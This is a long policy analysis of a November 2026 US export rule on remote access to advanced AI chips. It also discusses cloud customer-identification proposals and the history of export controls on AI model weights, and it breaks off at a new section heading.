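The November 2026 rule's main control, section 744.24 of the EAR, depends on how much computing power a foreign data centre supplies to companies from certain countries. BIS published it on 19 November in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS is taking public comments afterwards. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order tells agencies to use for artificial intelligence.)

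In the rule's introduction, BIS says it expects the rule to make it harder for companies based in China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models. It also warns that such models could help armed forces and intelligence agencies develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation.

### What triggers a licence

A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) advanced chips, or computers that contain them, if it knows that:

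- they are going to a data centre outside the United States;
- the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP;
- that access is "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5.

The control also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, while National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22.

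No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews each application case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to most direct sales to the same companies. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of renting a top-end chip in Japan than of buying one, depending on how BIS uses its discretion.

Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the control. Foreign goods with a small share of US parts are usually exempt, but a seller cannot rely on that exemption if it knows the chips inside will end up in a prohibited use, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

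The obligation also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese carmakers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer (in-country). The data centre therefore needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about this requirement and keep a record of the warning.

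BIS can also send an is-informed letter about a particular shipment if it sees a risk that the chips will be used for a prohibited purpose.

### Counting the customers

The limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's covered customers together. WilmerHale say BIS counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive at a data centre. On this reading, ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s in the same building would exceed the limit with a combined 15.8 million TPP, though none comes close alone. Katten describe the limit as applying to each company separately, so the ten start-ups would count as ten small customers.

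A provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's computing across several of its sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

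But a company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers would have 3,500 chips, and none of the providers would exceed the limit. The company could not easily train one large model on chips in five different places, but it could run five smaller projects at once.

The word "for" extends the control to customers from other countries that train models for a D:5 company, take part in training them, or provide models to such a company. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to build a model for a Shanghai bank is therefore covered. The category of customers that provide models could be very broad. If a French developer trains a model on rented chips for its European customers and later sells access to one firm in Beijing, it has provided a model to a D:5 company. BIS presumably did not mean to count all the French developer's computing power, but "providing" has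 no obvious lower limit.

### What suppliers must find out

A chip supplier has to rely on a data centre's checks to learn about the data centre's customers. Under a note to section 744.24, missing information is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead. A supplier that ships without resolving it would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

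The licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the supplier must also check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls part of the customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Suppose a Beijing company owns 30 per cent of an AI firm in Singapore whose other owners are Singaporean. The firm's headquarters and ultimate parent are not in China, so on a plain reading its rentals need no licence. But Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as if Chinese ownership or control were enough. A cautious supplier will probably treat the Singapore firm as Chinese.

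### Existing rentals and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing more than the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". The legal basis for this demand is uncertain, but the threat is serious because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers to one that can. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared can go ahead without a newly required licence if they arrive within 30 days.

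BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products or content. The software that picks the next video on a social media app is one example. The supplier must tell BIS which company is using the computing power, how much it uses and what checks the supplier made.

The exception is narrow because the tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and cannot generate new text, images or software or contain a model that does. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos but has also reportedly trained language models in Southeast Asia. Chips that only rank videos could qualify, but a cluster that ranks videos by day and trains a chatbot at night could not. A shopping site that uses a language model to summarise reviews before ranking products also seems not to qualify.

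Katten also found a contradiction. In one passage of the introduction, BIS says that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence, which would remove most of the exception. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### The five countries and the chip factories

A second control is the new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It depends only on the destination. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will divert the chips. A Malaysian bank that wants 16 H100s for its own use in Kuala Lumpur now needs a licence, although 16 is about 2 per cent of the limit on remote access and no Chinese company is involved. BIS considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. It can add other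 countries to the list.

The exemption for US-headquartered companies also covers those with an American ultimate parent. Microsoft could therefore receive chips in Johor without this licence, which a Malaysian competitor there would need. The exporter must report each transaction by the first business day of the following month. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so Microsoft would need a licence, like any other provider, to rent 5,000 of those H100s to Tencent. Holland & Knight also describe a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

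BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including restrictions on imports from them, tighter licensing of chips, and a lower status in the American export control system.

The rule also tightens controls on outsourced chip manufacturing. A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent advanced chips might design its own and pay a factory outside China to make them. BIS already told factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and the rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer is based. This affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption, because companies headquartered in Israel cannot use the simpler "authorized" status.

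When BIS cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, it removed the rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips and its exception for small orders, which resembles the new limit. The exception would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the Biden White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. WilmerHale call the new limit "notably low". The two limits measure different things, though, because the old one applied to chips a customer bought in a year and the new one applies to the computing power a data centre makes available.

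### How much computing power the limit allows

BIS did not convert the limit into numbers of chips. National Law Review calculated the following maximums from its own estimates of each chip's TPP.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most that stays within 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 chips |
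| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 racks |

Dividing the limit of 12 million by 16, for 16-bit numbers, gives a peak of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak, they deliver 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in a 30-day month. At that rate, a customer would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply. Training with 8-bit numbers, on which the H100 runs twice as fast, could halve these times.

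No company would spend ten years on one model, so the limit rules out training at the current frontier, but it still allows large training runs below that level. For example, a customer within the limit could use 757 H100s to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, which was among China's best models at the end of 2024, in about five months.

Smaller models are much faster to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the data. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 7 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion fragments, which required about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The customer could train it in just over three days. Adapting a published model takes even less computing power, and running one takes very little. A server with eight H200s has enough memory for a full copy of V3, so a data centre within the limit could run 94 copies at once, each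 serving many users.

These possibilities will grow if the limit stays the same. At the rate of improvement in algorithms that Scharre reported in 2024, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about a seventh of that in two years. A customer within the limit could then train it in about 18 months.

A low limit still makes sense for slowing China's AI industry, because it makes large clusters hard to assemble from small pieces. To replace 15,000 B200s, a company would have to find at least 46 unlinked data centres, and even then it could not use the chips together efficiently. Under a limit of 100 million TPP, it would have needed six. But no plausible limit would be low enough to prevent misuse by a weapons laboratory that needs only 64 chips.

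### Which customers the rule covers

| Customer | Aggregate TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | 83 million | Yes |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider | 540 million | Yes |
| Chinese military institute, 500 H100s in Johor | 7.9 million | Not by itself |
| Criminal group based outside D:5, 5,000 H100s in Johor | 79 million | No |
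| Chinese AI laboratory, 5,000 H100s in Virginia | 79 million | No |

If the press accounts of their rentals are accurate, both INF Tech and Tencent are far above the limit. INF Tech's cluster is nearly seven times the limit, and Tencent's would be 45 times. At 40 per cent of peak speed, INF Tech's could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months and Tencent's in about 86 days. Even if Tencent has only half of the 15,000 chips, its provider would need a licence to continue the rental after February.

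The military institute's 500 H100s use about two-thirds of the 12 million limit. The data centre needs a licence under section 744.24 only if its other customers from D:5 countries push the total over that limit, which would take about 258 more H100s. Whether the institute can rent the chips may therefore depend on whether an unrelated customer, such as a Chinese game developer, is renting chips in the same data centre.

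The control would cover a larger military project but might not hinder it much. An army institute that wanted 2,000 H100s for 100 days could avoid needing a licence by using 757 instead. The same training would then take about 264 days, a delay of less than six months.

Other controls could still apply to the smaller order. If the data centre has fewer than 1,000 such chips, the institute is its main user, so the 2023 control, as BIS reads it, requires a licence. The end-use controls apply to an order of any size if the provider knows the work is for military intelligence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS's May 2025 policy statement treats training a model for any company from an arms-embargoed country as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. This gives suppliers a reason to check. The statement has no 12-million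 limit, so it could do more than the new rule to stop a small military customer, if the supplier investigates and finds out what the work is for.

**The criminal group.** Section 744.24 applies only to customers connected with D:5 countries or Macau. A ransomware gang based elsewhere could rent ten times the limit without anyone needing a licence under that section, although the provider might break other laws if it knew what the gang was doing. Russia is a D:5 country, so a Russian gang's rentals count in principle, but the gang could rent through a shell company registered elsewhere. It could also stay well below the limit, because known criminal groups have used models that other people trained.

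The laboratory in Virginia needs no licence, because its chips have never left the United States. Katten describe the control as covering data centres anywhere in the world, but Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) more accurately describes it as applying to operators of chips at non-US data centres. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents 500 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Johor from a provider that runs the two sites as one system. Together the chips exceed the limit, and BIS could argue that the American ones count towards the total for the data centre in Johor.

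### First reactions and changes

Most early published reactions came from law firms advising the companies affected. They generally expected the rule to create a lot of work, even for companies with no Chinese customers. Katten advised providers to put resale bans and rights to suspend service into their contracts. It also advised banks that lend to data centres to examine export controls before approving a loan. A lender could otherwise finance a building whose largest tenant needs a licence that BIS then refuses.

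The firms were more critical of BIS's claims about earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster called those claims "contestable", and National Law Review mocked the idea that companies had been unknowingly breaking the rule since 2023. Morrison Foerster also said companies should comment on the 12-million limit and the method of adding up linked sites in particular.

By late November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had posted instructions for the reports that exempt companies must file, with a warning that they may change. The instructions are linked from its home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres with existing Chinese customers need their licences only four weeks later, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the limit.

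## How cloud providers could identify prohibited customers

A control on renting computers works only if their owner knows who is using them. The November 2026 rule depends on where a tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered, and the end-use controls depend on what the tenant is doing. BIS can presume that a supplier knows whatever it failed to ask, but it can't use that presumption to identify tenants.

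Public records give providers much of what they need to identify a company like Tencent, whose headquarters location is undisputed. A ransomware gang has no public headquarters and may operate from a country that is not under embargo. The worldwide control on biological weapons covers such a group only if the provider knows about the weapon. Unless intelligence agencies already know of the group, the provider's own checks may be the only chance to identify it.

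Cloud companies have usually done little to check who their customers are. When the Commerce Department asked them in 2021 what they collected before opening an account, the only common practice they described was collecting an email address and a means of payment.

### The January 2024 proposal

The United States came closest to a general identity check with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American IaaS providers. The effort began as a response to hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. A foreign reseller may have no record of who they were. In *Executive Order 13984*, Trump (2021) told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties concerning resellers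 and the training of large models.

Under the proposal, each provider would write its own identification programme and collect at least every applicant's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25 per cent. If five partners each held 20 per cent, none would meet the ownership test, so the provider would have to work out which of them exercised substantial control.

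The provider would use these facts to distinguish foreign customers from American ones. It would not have to verify the identities of American customers. For foreign customers and owners, it would check documents or other evidence until it had a reasonable belief about who they were. If it could not establish this, it would refuse the account, or monitor it closely while trying again and close it if those attempts failed. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

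Foreign resellers, which rent capacity from an American provider and sell it on, would have to run the same checks. If BIS asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the American provider would have ten days to supply it. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not carrying out the programme, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. The proposal did not treat the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers.

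The AI part required providers to report when they knew that a foreign customer could use rented computing power to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes an analysis by Tim Fist, who explained that the provider would have 15 days to send the customer's details, the amount of computing power, the expected dates and the protection for the model's weights. Fist found the definition of a reportable model circular. Its only firm number was "at least tens of billions of parameters", a size that several freely available models had already reached. BIS planned to set the technical conditions later. The 2023 order had used 10²⁶ operations as a provisional threshold.

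BIS could also have ordered providers to block a particular foreigner, or everyone in a country that many hackers used. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, and the order would have lapsed after a year unless extended. Such an order might work against a military institute that keeps its name, but a hacker who changes servers within days would have moved on before providers had to comply.

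ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal but argued that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective. Some companies had told the department in 2021 that capable hackers would get past any identity check.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the proposed rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed it as proposed in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order that called for the reseller duties and the training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order at the same time, so BIS may still have a basis for finalizing the identity-check requirement.

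### Thorough checks on a few customers

Three months earlier, Egan and Heim had proposed a narrower but much more demanding scheme. It would apply only to customers, including domestic developers, who used about as much computation as training GPT-4, which they reported had cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would collect incorporation papers, lists of directors and board members, and the owners' birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers, then compare them with government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for.

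The provider would have to report a customer to the government for reasons such as presence on the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding or large flows of data to such a country. Egan and Heim expected that customers would rarely reach the threshold unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team. For customers whose needs grow gradually, they suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.

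*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Egan and Heim wrote with six colleagues, proposes a larger role for providers. Besides identifying customers, providers would check whether customers use the machines as they claim to, and cut off those that break the rules. The paper notes that existing American proposals did not let the government make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later.

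Neither scheme would examine a criminal group that rents 64 chips. Egan and Heim accept this, and say that a threshold low enough to catch every dangerous small model would produce too much information to be useful. They suggest light checks on everyone under the 2021 order and thorough checks only on the largest customers. That combination suits the two aims of export controls better than either scheme alone, because the thorough checks would find a rival's leading laboratories and only the light checks would reach a criminal group.

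### The condition on chips sold to China

BIS has since added customer checks to its chip rules. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, a January 2025 rule on chip manufacturing introduced a know-your-customer vetting form. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales made the Chinese buyer's own customer checks a condition of the easier licensing policy.

Under that rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the buyer's procedures must keep out companies on the Entity List, military and military-intelligence users, and weapons projects. A data centre or its IaaS customer also may not give any of these parties remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the rule would require a Shenzhen start-up that trained a public chatbot on rented H200s to stop army institutes from sending it prompts.

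The rule calls for "rigorous" procedures but, unlike the 2024 proposal, does not specify which facts the data centre must collect, how it must verify them or what share of ownership counts. A larger weakness is that the rule would rely on a Chinese company to screen out the Chinese army. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help the intelligence services when told to, and American officials cannot inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's consent. BIS says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications using methods it considers appropriate.

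### What a provider can see

A provider learns a good deal about its customers from running and billing for its machines. The table uses the categories in *Governing Through the Cloud* and adds ownership.

| Information | What it can show | How a customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment, internet address | Who placed the order and who is paying | False papers, a front person, a disguised connection |
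| Ownership | Who controls the customer | Owners in name only; shares just below the limit |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computation the customer can have done | Hardly at all with one provider |
| Network traffic and power use | Whether chips are working together, and probably whether they are training or running a model | Changing the program, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and weights | What the model is for | Providers do not normally look |

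Large training runs are fairly easy to recognise. Thousands of chips stay busy for weeks and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, while little data goes to or from the internet. A chatbot serving the public, by contrast, has a steady stream of requests and replies.

*Governing Through the Cloud* reports a 2022 experiment in which software learned to classify jobs from such measurements. Using data from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, the software distinguished ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. Classifying jobs on a commercial cloud would be harder, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise a job.

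Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low for software that identifies reportable training runs. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are training runs that it must report. Software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would find 19 of them but also flag 499 other jobs. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by ignoring customers with too few chips for a large run, but it would then miss a weapons laboratory using 64 chips.

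None of these measurements reveals the purpose of a model. Confidential computing, which lets chips such as the H100 run a program in a sealed area that the provider cannot read, might help a little. A customer could use it to prove one fact, such as which dataset it had trained on, without revealing anything else. The technique was still unproven for this use in 2024, and it also makes it easier for a dishonest customer to hide its work from the provider.

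### One suspicious order

Suppose a company registered in Singapore four months ago asks an American provider for 1,000 H100s in Virginia for 60 days. It says it will use them to run a customer-service chatbot. An unrelated firm in Hong Kong is paying, and the Singapore company's only shareholder is a director of 40 other companies.

A provider that asks only for an email address and a payment would open the account. The 2024 proposal would require providers to form a reasonable belief about who really owned the company, and the shareholder's 40 directorships suggest a nominee for the real owner. The provider asks who is behind the business, and the customer produces an investment agreement with the Hong Kong firm and the passport of that firm's owner. Both look genuine, so the provider accepts the order.

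The full rental is 1.44 million chip-hours, about half of what DeepSeek disclosed for training V3. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the threshold in the 2023 order, so no training report is due, and it is also too little to trigger Egan and Heim's thorough checks.

In the second week, the chips are running at full capacity day and night, with heavy traffic among them and almost none to the internet. This looks like training. When the provider asks, the customer says it has decided to build its own chatbot model, which may be true. The provider still does not know what the model will do, but it now knows that the customer described its work incorrectly and had an obscure source of money. It can close the account, and under BIS's guidance it should at least resolve these red flags before continuing service.

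A better-prepared customer would probably have passed the checks by saying "training" at the start, paying from its own account and appointing a shareholder with no other companies.

### Shell companies, resellers and divided work

Banks deal with shell companies by investigating their riskiest customers in depth, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. A cloud provider could do this for a $50 million training run. But a week with 64 H100s, at $3 per chip-hour, brings in only about $32,000, and someone trying out one chip for an evening pays less than $20, so a serious investigation would soon cost more than the sale is worth. Spending more on investigations does not solve the problem for the largest customers either. Welch cites Fist's warning that anyone who can afford to train a leading model can also afford false papers and shell companies.

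Registers of company owners would make it cheaper for cloud providers to identify customers. Egan and Heim hoped that a US law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury from January 2024 would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A foreign group using an American shell company and front person might also have avoided verification under the 2024 proposal, because the provider would have mistaken the customer for a domestic one.

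A reseller stands between the provider and the user, as in Tencent's reported deal in Japan. The 2024 proposal would make American providers responsible for their resellers. Providers would have to audit resellers and deal with contract disputes, and if they dropped a careless reseller, its honest customers would lose service too. Resellers might also hesitate to share their customer lists with a provider that could approach those customers directly.

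A customer can also divide its work among several providers to stay below the limit at each one. Bank customers similarly split up their cash transactions after American banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime. A customer that trains a model for a month with one provider and then moves the half-trained weights to another can stay below the reporting limit at both. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total, since each provider would still see an unusually large cluster.

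If a customer spreads the work over many small clusters at different providers, the providers would have to share customer information to detect it. American competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, although regulators have said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats is unlikely to raise legal concerns. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both of their customer lists without revealing the others. The method fails if the customer uses a different shell company with each provider.

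The largest projects are hard to split across many small clusters, and a group that needs only one small cluster does not need to split its work.

### The privacy objection

Many AI developers rent computing power from companies that compete with them. Welch, cited by Fist, asks whether a French laboratory would want its American provider tracking what kinds of model it was building, as the 2024 reports might have required. Foreign customers also have reason to worry about the US government. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

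Supporters reply that providers can detect a large training run from measurements they already take, without opening a customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that providers could report only suspected violations, and could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government.

The reply is good for measurements of computing but much weaker for identity. Passports and home addresses are personal whatever technology stores them, and finding a criminal group means collecting them from very many harmless customers. The 2024 proposal made some concessions by limiting which employees could see the records and leaving out national identity numbers, which BIS thought too burdensome to verify. Egan and Heim ask for identity numbers, but only from a handful of customers.

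### Who would check the checkers

Providers lose revenue when they turn customers away, so someone has to make sure they reject prohibited ones. The 2024 proposal required providers to certify each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer, with civil or criminal penalties for violations. But a provider that asked customers few questions could truthfully report few failures.

Egan and Heim report that few banks complied with similar reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance with financial-crime rules. Cloud checks limited to a few large customers would cost a tiny fraction of that, but checks on every foreign account could become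 expensive.

The president's 2024 budget included $229 million for FinCEN, the Treasury unit that oversees the banks' reports, including money for 350 staff. Congress gave BIS $191 million that year for all its work, from licensing machine tools to investigating smugglers. Cloud customers would add to that work, and BIS has no equivalent of the banking system's long-established network for sharing intelligence between countries. Egan and Heim recommended a new unit in the Commerce Department, spot checks on large customers and rewards for employees who report violations. The rewards may cost the least, since a provider's own staff are more likely than an official in Washington to know that a customer's story makes no sense.

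## Controls on model weights

A customer that trains a model on rented chips can download the weights, after which the cloud provider cannot control how the model is used. Some governments and researchers therefore want export controls on the weights. The United States tried this in January 2025 by adding an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List.

### Why weights suit export law, and why they escape it

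Controls on weights avoid the main legal difficulty with controlling rented computing power, because a developer in San Francisco who transmits a weights file to Dubai is exporting an item. BIS can describe the file on a list and require a licence to send it.

Weights are the part of a model most worth controlling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created 4E091, explains that developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and that rivals can sometimes reconstruct them. But without trained weights, the model's output is meaningless. Producing new weights for a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily than someone who only uses its chatbot.

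But weights are very easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of a billion bits per second would copy it in about two and a quarter hours, and the file would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the time, though it usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. By contrast, INF Tech's chips in Jakarta came in server racks that somebody had to build, ship and power.

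An inspector can notice that a smuggled chip is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a copy on a public message board, and Meta had no way to recall it.

A thief would still need chips to run the model, but not many. A control that keeps a group from training such a model would therefore do little to stop it from running a stolen copy. Two servers with eight H200s each could hold the trillion-parameter model. At $3 per chip-hour, they would cost $48 an hour to rent, and they would be far below the limit in the November 2026 rule.

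### What ECCN 4E091 required

The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. At six operations per weight for each word fragment, a model with a trillion weights that used all of them for every fragment would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion fragments.

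Sending such weights to any country required a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 of its closest partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company qualified if its headquarters and ultimate parent were both in these places. It could also keep weights in a third country outside Group D:5 and Macau if the storage site met certain security requirements. Google, for example, could have put weights in its own data centre in Mumbai, but an Indian company could not have used the exception even for an office in London.

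Applications to send weights to companies headquartered anywhere else, including Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist organisation permanent access to all the model's capabilities, and that weights were more likely to be diverted because they were easy to copy. In one passage BIS said it would apply the presumption to every application, but the regulation applied it only to recipients headquartered outside the favoured places.

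The rule also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. If a laboratory in Mumbai had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Dubai or to give them to another company in Mumbai. BIS treated the chips as a major component of the "plant" that produced the weights, so the weights would have been subject to the EAR because the chips were. Fine-tuning the model later on Chinese chips would not have exempted it. This foreign direct product rule also covered a model trained in Shenzhen on smuggled chips, although BIS would have had few ways to enforce it there.

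American cloud companies had to watch for one way around the licence. The US subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, could train a covered model on machines in Virginia and then send the weights to its parent. BIS made this a red flag and told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classed weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign national in California could have been a deemed export. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured country, whatever the employees' nationality. A Chinese engineer on an American laboratory's permanent staff could therefore have kept working on its models. The exemption appears not to have covered a separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea, and a researcher on a short visit might not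 have qualified. Even so, this approach was much more practical than the June 2026 directive's restriction on foreign nationals.

### Fine-tuned models

BIS left published weights off the list and wanted companies to be able to adapt them without a licence for the result. A company could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training, or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

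Suppose the best published model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and matching it would take the same amount. The allowance is a quarter of that, or 3 × 10²⁵. A company that downloads the model and adds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations can export its private version without a licence under 4E091. If it adds 5 × 10²⁵, it needs a licence, because it has exceeded the allowance and the total of 1.7 × 10²⁶ is above the general threshold.

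This allowance was more than large enough to permit misuse. A customer with 757 H100s, the most allowed under the November 2026 limit on remote access, would need more than two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas the "uncensored" version of Llama 2 that Scharre described took 19 hours of training.

The entry also excluded closed models trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. BIS thought nobody would divert a closed model if a better one was free to download. As published models improved, the effective threshold would have risen above 10²⁶.

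### Twenty-two months on the books

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The security requirements for storing weights had a later deadline, January 2026. On 13 May, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

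The announcement did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review. GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the existing rule was a rule covered by the Act, and BIS had not sent that instruction to Congress.

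BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier said the rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with a simpler framework for exporting American AI. In mid-2026, Miller Chevalier found that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

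The November 2026 rule on remote access finally removed ECCN 4E091, along with most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists two parts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept, both concerning chips: a licence exception for manufacturing them and the worldwide foreign direct product rule. The BIS press release announcing the change did not mention model weights.

There is therefore no record of how the control would have worked, including how many licences developers would have sought and whether foreign laboratories would have applied for US licences before moving their own models. A developer that exported covered weights without a licence after 15 May 2025 may technically have broken the regulation, but BIS had said it would not enforce it.

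### What governs weights now

Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR. With 4E091 gone, a general-purpose model's weights normally fall into EAR99, the category for unlisted items, and need a licence only for certain recipients or uses. The table compares the old entry with current law for an American developer exporting a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming no published model is as capable.

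| Recipient | Under 4E091 as written | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British hospital group in London | No licence, through the exception | No licence |
| Bank headquartered in Dubai | Licence; presumption of denial | No licence unless there are red flags |
| Ordinary AI company in Beijing, not on the Entity List | Licence; presumption of denial | Apparently no licence |
| Chinese company on the Entity List | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence for most listed companies |
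| Chinese army's intelligence bureau | Licence; presumption of denial | Licence; presumption of denial |

The third row is the most surprising because the developer would need a licence to send the Beijing company a single H100, but apparently not to send it model weights trained on many thousands of them. The same is true of a Chinese army institute that designs tanks, unless it is on the Entity List, because section 744.21 does not cover EAR99 weights for China.

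Leading American developers have a commercial interest in guarding their weights and selling access instead, so most such transfers are unlikely. BIS can also stop a particular transfer with an is-informed letter, as the June 2026 directive showed. A letter works quickly, but it works only if officials know about the model and the developer in advance.

### Training computation as a measure of danger

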